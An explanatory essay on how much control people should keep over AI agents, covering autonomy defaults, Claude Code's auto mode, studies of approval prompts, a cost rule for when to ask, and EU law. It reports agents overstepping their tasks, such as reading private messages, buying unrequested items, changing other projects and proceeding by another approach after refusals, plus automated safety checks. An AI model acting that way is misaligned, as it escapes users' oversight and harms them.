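In an easy choice, a person can in principle rank the options by how much she values them. When deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, she mainly needs a good forecast. AI can find information faster and predict outcomes more accurately than she can, so it would often decide better.

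In a hard choice, neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either. Villiger's example is a person choosing between becoming a physician, who helps others, and a philosopher, who pursues truth. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for physicians would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par".

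Following Chang, Villiger says the person can then commit to one option by giving herself a new reason for it. For example, she might decide to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being, and choose medicine for that reason. Before she commits, neither career is better for her, so an AI agent can't identify a better one. It could still help by discussing the options. It might even write the reason she adopts, if she recognises it as a reason and doesn't accept it just because the AI produced it.

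An AI agent that learns from behaviour may not detect that a person faces a hard choice. Someone who finds tennis and football on a par and commits to tennis will keep choosing tennis, just like someone who always preferred it. Someone who drifts between them will seem indifferent. The agent could therefore make a decision that the person needed to make herself. Villiger thinks this is most likely to matter in life-changing choices, because they often involve a conflict between fundamental values.

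Not all philosophers accept that options can be on a par. Some think hard choices are hard only because people lack information. If they are right, one career is better for her, and a sufficiently well-informed agent might know which. So whether an AI agent could decide better than a person in such cases depends partly on an unsettled question about value.

A transformative choice leads to an experience so unfamiliar that the person choosing can't know in advance what it will be like, and it may also change what she values. The usual example is becoming a parent. Becoming a doctor may be another, at least for a student who has never been responsible for a dying patient. AI could tell her how thousands of similar people felt about their careers, but she might react differently. The data also can't show whether she should give more weight to her current values or to those she would have as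 a doctor. Villiger concludes that AI can't make such a choice rational if it wasn't already.

AI can still be useful to her. If nine in ten students with her interests left medicine within five years, she would surely want to know, even though it wouldn't prove that she would leave too. She can also safely give an agent the easy parts of most career decisions, such as comparing fees or estimating her chances of admission. But if the agent enrolled her in medical school while she was still hesitating, it would have no good claim to know better than she does. It would also take the choice away from her, and most people want their careers to reflect their own choices.

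### A driver who insists on steering

The arguments for letting people keep control are much weaker when somebody else bears the risk. Suppose a driver loves steering, but her car would drive more safely by itself. In this invented example, she has a serious crash on 3 trips in every million when she steers, and the car has one on 1 trip in every million. If she takes 500 trips a year, her steering causes one extra crash every 1,000 years on average. If a million drivers do the same, they cause 1,000 extra crashes a year.

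The driver can accept the risk to herself, but a cyclist in the next lane hasn't agreed to any. Mill holds that a case is no longer a matter of liberty once there is a definite risk of damage to other people. He would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, though he wouldn't punish a man simply for being drunk. Likewise, the driver's authority over her own affairs doesn't extend to the cyclist's safety. Her pleasure in steering still counts for something, but how much she would pay for it can't settle the matter.

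Mill doesn't think every loss to others justifies interference. Someone who does well in a competitive exam disappoints the other candidates, but they have no right to stop her. The same applies to the chip-trading game. A player who made the AI's offers smaller could deprive the other players of some gains they might have hoped for, but the chips were hers. The cyclist has a much stronger complaint, because the driver puts his life at risk.

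That doesn't yet show that she must stop steering. All driving endangers other people, and societies allow some of that risk. Whether she should stop depends largely on how large the extra risk is and whether the car can reduce it without taking over. Buijsman and colleagues describe driver-support systems that nudge the steering wheel and change the pressure in the accelerator pedal while the driver keeps driving. These didn't slow drivers' reactions, whereas people in self-driving cars react more slowly the more they trust the car. If such a system made her nearly as safe as the automated car, she could keep steering with little added risk to anyone else. If the difference in risk remained large, the cyclist's safety should come first.

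The same limit applies to people who want to delegate. A driver who would rather read has no right to let the car steer on an icy road if she would drive more safely herself.

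## How much an AI agent should do without asking

Few people tell an AI agent how much control they want before they start using it, so it starts with an autonomy default, which is how much it does without asking unless the user changes the settings. Many people never change them because they are content, busy or unaware that the settings exist. For those people, whoever picked the default has decided how much they delegate. Others look at the settings but leave them alone because they assume the default is what the developer recommends.

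No default suits everyone, since people differ in whether they pay to choose or to avoid choosing. A good range of settings would help, but agents often lacked one in early summer 2026. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents tended either to interrupt users with frequent approval requests or to rely on automatic review that users could barely see or influence.

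### Claude Code's change of default

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before changing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as purposefully conservative, but it kept developers from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers avoided the interruptions by switching off permission checks altogether. In March 2026, Anthropic offered an alternative called auto mode, in which an automatic check reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to.

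At first, users had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Users who had already picked another default would keep it, though some would see a message asking whether to switch. Enterprise customers still had to opt in for the time being. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on the three plans, extending it well beyond programmers.

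Anthropic mainly argued that approval prompts had stopped protecting people, because users approved 97% of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of the actions were probably harmless. If 1% of actions were unwanted, a user who read every request with perfect attention would approve 99%. A more telling figure is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, so they were willing to say no. But a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

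The better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding task, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

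There are several reasons for caution. Anthropic sells the product and has commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions, since it reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might read more carefully when their own work is at risk. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. Their success rate would still have to be more than six times higher to match the automatic check. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped in this experiment. This matters because a check that stopped every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

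The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as damaging a live business system, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the difference was in the same direction as in the experiment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

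### Why people stop reading the prompts

Repetition is part of the reason people stop reading permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Among the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they say.

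Many prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

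Repetition may not be the whole problem, because a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found little sign that fewer prompts make people more careful. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve all 18 actions. For another group, an AI model let 8 actions through and asked about the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. The second group blocked 54% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the first.

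Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and nobody had real money or messages at stake. Some participants may also have welcomed actions outside the task. In the group that had to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

### What experienced users do

People seem to supervise an agent differently as they use it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the months when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten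 times.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each action to stepping in when necessary. The reasons for the interruptions fit this interpretation. The most common, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, and in 7% of cases users wanted to take the next step themselves. However, a user who interrupts may still have missed what mattered most. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the figures don't show that any one person changed.

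Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation in only 11%. Someone who values choosing gains more from being asked which of two approaches she prefers than from being asked to approve one.

Developers sound more cautious in surveys than these records might suggest. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 63% of the 1,100 developers and other professionals surveyed rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems. In a survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel (2026), 65% of those using agents let them change data with a human involved, 25% gave them full autonomy and 10% let them only read data. These answers resemble the public's stated wish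 for agents that ask first. But even developers who approve every request unread can say that a human is involved, so the surveys measure nominal control, and effective control may be much rarer.

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

A simple rule helps to show what these findings mean for a default. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a design for a real agent. The agent should ask before an action when

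p × r × L + d > c

Here p is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, and r is the chance that she catches an unwanted action when the agent asks. L is what she loses if an unwanted action goes ahead, d is how much she values deciding for herself, and c is what she loses by being interrupted. Multiplying p, r and L gives the average loss that asking prevents.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that she doesn't want a purchase, an unwanted purchase would cost her $500, and an interruption costs her $1 in time and attention. She doesn't mind who decides, so d is zero. The value of asking then depends on how carefully she reads:

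catches 90% of unwanted actions: 0.01 × 0.9 × $500 = $4.50

catches 13.6%, like the testers: 0.01 × 0.136 × $500 = $0.68

Asking is worth $1 of her time if she reads attentively enough to have a catch rate above 20%. The testers' catch rate was below that even early in their sessions. At their average rate, asking would be worth the $1 only if the possible loss were more than about $735.

Whether the agent should ask can also depend on how much the user values making the decision herself (d). If an inattentive user values it at 50 cents, asking her is worth $0.68 + $0.50 = $1.18, and the agent should ask. If she would pay $4 to avoid the decision, d is −$4. Asking is then worth only 50 cents even when she is attentive, so the agent should not ask.

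People like control, but that isn't enough to justify every prompt. The user gets the 50 cents only if she really makes a decision. Someone who clicks yes without reading has chosen very little, and participants in the flight simulator felt less responsible for a manoeuvre when all they did was press the last button. A user who has stopped catching mistakes probably no longer gets much satisfaction from the prompts either.

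An automatic check changes the sum by stopping many unwanted actions before they reach her. If it stops 89% of them, p falls from 1% to 0.11%:

0.0011 × 0.9 × $500 = $0.50

Now asking is worthwhile even for the attentive user only if the loss could exceed about $1,010. An ordinary user may not catch what the check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of them, or about 5%. At that rate, asking is worthwhile only if the loss could exceed about $17,500. This supports Anthropic's advice to review only high-stakes changes personally, but also suggests that the review must be much more careful than the usual click to approve.

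The 89% applies to dangerous commands. A check for danger is not designed to stop a safe but unwanted choice, such as booking a hotel across the city from the traveller's sister, so p would hardly fall for choices of that kind.

Each prompt may also make the user less likely to catch an unwanted action at later prompts. Say an agent asks about 50 trivial actions and then about one that could cost $5,000, again with a 1% chance that the user doesn't want it. If the 50 prompts reduce her catch rate from 17% to 5%, the value of asking about the important action drops from $8.50 to $2.50. The trivial prompts therefore cost her $6 in lost protection on top of $50 in interruptions, and a developer who considers each prompt separately will miss the $6.

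The rule also treats actions as independent, which they rarely are in a long task. Earlier work by Eric Horvitz used expected utility to time single decisions, and *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to tasks with many steps. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 6 of 20. If the user checks only at the end, 15 steps have to be redone. An extra check after step 10 reduces that to 5. Each check also takes time, so the model calculates the spacing that minimises the total time spent checking and redoing steps.

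In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes. They finished about 14% faster with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the checks along the way. Checks can therefore save time as well as satisfy a wish for control. The best spacing depends on how often the agent goes wrong, and Zhou and colleagues were considering agents that failed most long tasks. Today's agents are much more reliable, so by the same reasoning they would need fewer checks.

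### Seven possible policies

A developer can choose between several policies, or combine them. They serve different reasons for wanting control.

| Policy | What the agent does when it books a weekend trip | Reason for wanting control that it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask always | Asks before every form and payment | All of them, but only if the user reads the requests |
| Act always | Books everything and reports afterwards | None; it suits people who would rather not choose |
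| Ask by stakes and reversibility | Asks before buying a ticket that she can't return | Distrust of the machine, and having to answer for the result |
| Approve plans, not steps | Shows her the route, hotel and budget before it starts | Valuing the choice itself |
| Delay with a veto | Announces a refundable booking and waits ten minutes | Distrust of the machine, and an occasional wish to choose |
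| Make users choose a setting | Asks on first use which actions need permission | Wanting to decide how much to delegate |
| Learn each user's wishes | Stops asking about seats but still asks about hotels | Whichever reasons lie behind her past choices |

Asking about everything can push people to let the agent act without asking at all. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Those users ended up with less protection than a more moderate default would have given them. Prompts can also make people feel more in control than they are. Yan's participants reported feeling about equally in control under every arrangement, including the one in which they blocked the least.

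Letting the agent do everything without asking avoids this, and it may be right for tasks such as sorting photographs into folders, where mistakes do little harm. It is a poor default for a general-purpose agent, because people who never open the settings would not have agreed to any specific action.

Having the agent decide when to ask based on stakes and reversibility follows the rule most closely, since prompts appear only where L is large. It also matches what developers say they already do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to change or delete something or to gain wider powers over the computer, and 98% were more willing to let an agent read than do other things. This approach could also mean far fewer prompts. In Anthropic's study of agents that customers had built on its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. That figure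 is Claude's estimate, and it could be higher in other fields, because nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action and how. But an action can have permanent effects even if it changes nothing on the computer. When an agent reads someone's private messages, its developer or the user's employer may see them too, and that can't be undone. Stakes are also a poor guide to what people want to choose for themselves. Most people would much rather keep control of choosing a $20 birthday present than of paying a $300 electricity bill.

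Approving plans suits such people better, because a plan still contains the interesting decisions. The rule also supports this approach. If users rejected only plans they didn't want, p × r is 0.39. Even if reading a plan costs $5 in time, asking is then worthwhile once a wrong plan would cost more than about $13. Some users may have rejected a plan only to adjust a detail, in which case the threshold would be higher.

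Plan approval can't keep an agent to the plan. One developer in the interviews gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. For example, an agent refused permission to book one hotel could still book another, unless the user had refused to spend the money at all.

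Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This is easier on people who don't care, since they needn't click anything. If an announcement takes only 10 cents' worth of the user's attention and catches 5% of unwanted actions, it still prevents 25 cents of loss on the $500 purchase, so it passes the test that an ordinary prompt failed. These figures are invented, and the countdown works only if the user is there to see it. A ten-minute delay doesn't protect a user who is asleep, which is a good reason to limit it to actions she can undo in the morning. The students who disliked an agent sending an email unseen would probably have minded less if it had waited a minute, but they would still have had to notice the countdown to cancel the email.

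### Letting users set or teach the default

In Yan's experiment, the group that had to choose its own settings blocked the smallest share of the agent's excessive actions, although making users choose seems to respect everyone because nobody gets a default she didn't pick. Before the simulated day began, the 35 people in this group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the agent asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, the lowest rate of the three groups.

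The comparison with the group that approved everything is fairly reliable, but the difference from the group with automatic review could be due to chance once Yan allows for the number of comparisons. The experiment also doesn't show why people with rules approved more. Having set rules may have reassured them, or the people who saw these prompts may have been more permissive to begin with, since those who had chosen "never" didn't see them.

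Choosing "ask" was often reasonable, because a rule against spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. But every time the agent tried to read private information, it was going beyond its task, and 23 of the 35 people still preferred to decide case by case. People seem to prefer keeping a decision open to settling it in advance. A developer who presents "ask" as the cautious middle option should therefore show how many prompts it will produce.

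It may also matter who proposes the change. *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) compares users' responses when they hand over a task themselves with their responses when the technology starts the handover. Before August, Claude Code users had to turn automatic approval on. Afterwards, Anthropic started the handover, and users who preferred the old arrangement had to take control back. Two people with identical settings may therefore have agreed to very different things. If the decision belongs to the user, asking once whether to switch is better than making the change silently, even if most people would have said yes.

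An agent could instead learn from each user's behaviour. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that infers guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback. It checks in less often on work where it has earned her trust and more often on unfamiliar work. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach to personal data, studying what influences people's permission decisions in order to make those decisions for them. Only an agent with this policy could learn that one traveller cares about hotels, that another cares about seats, and that a third would rather not be asked about either.

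Approvals are poor evidence of what people want. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are unwanted and the user catches 13.6% of those, she will approve about 86 of them, and an agent that learned only from her approvals would record all 86 as things she likes. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating approvals as preferences, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Rejected plans, interruptions and undone actions probably reveal more, since each takes some effort. Yan suggests that the agent propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For example, after she has approved several messages to her sister, it could offer to stop asking about those while still asking about messages to anyone new.

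A sensible default for most people would combine several of these policies. The agent would show a plan at the start, carry out reversible steps with an automatic check in the background, and ask before doing anything expensive, irreversible or visible to other people. This default wouldn't suit someone who enjoys making small, easily reversed choices herself. She needs a simple way to reserve certain decisions, such as choosing presents or restaurants, and the agent should then ask her about them however little is at stake.

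### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These requirements do not apply yet. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on machines. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

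A traveller who uses an agent to book her own holiday has none of these duties, because the Act doesn't count someone acting for private purposes as a deployer. The rule also doesn't require the agent to ask her before it pays. If an employer used the same agent to reject job applicants, both the employer and the provider of the resulting system could have duties.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, only oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act exempts police and border authorities in some cases.

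Anthropic argues against laws that would make humans approve every action, saying they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment with the testers supports it, and so does the rule's emphasis on effective oversight. An employer could have a recruiter approve 500 rejections in a morning. She would nominally control each decision, but if she had no time to read the applications, the employer would struggle to show that she had the support the Act requires.
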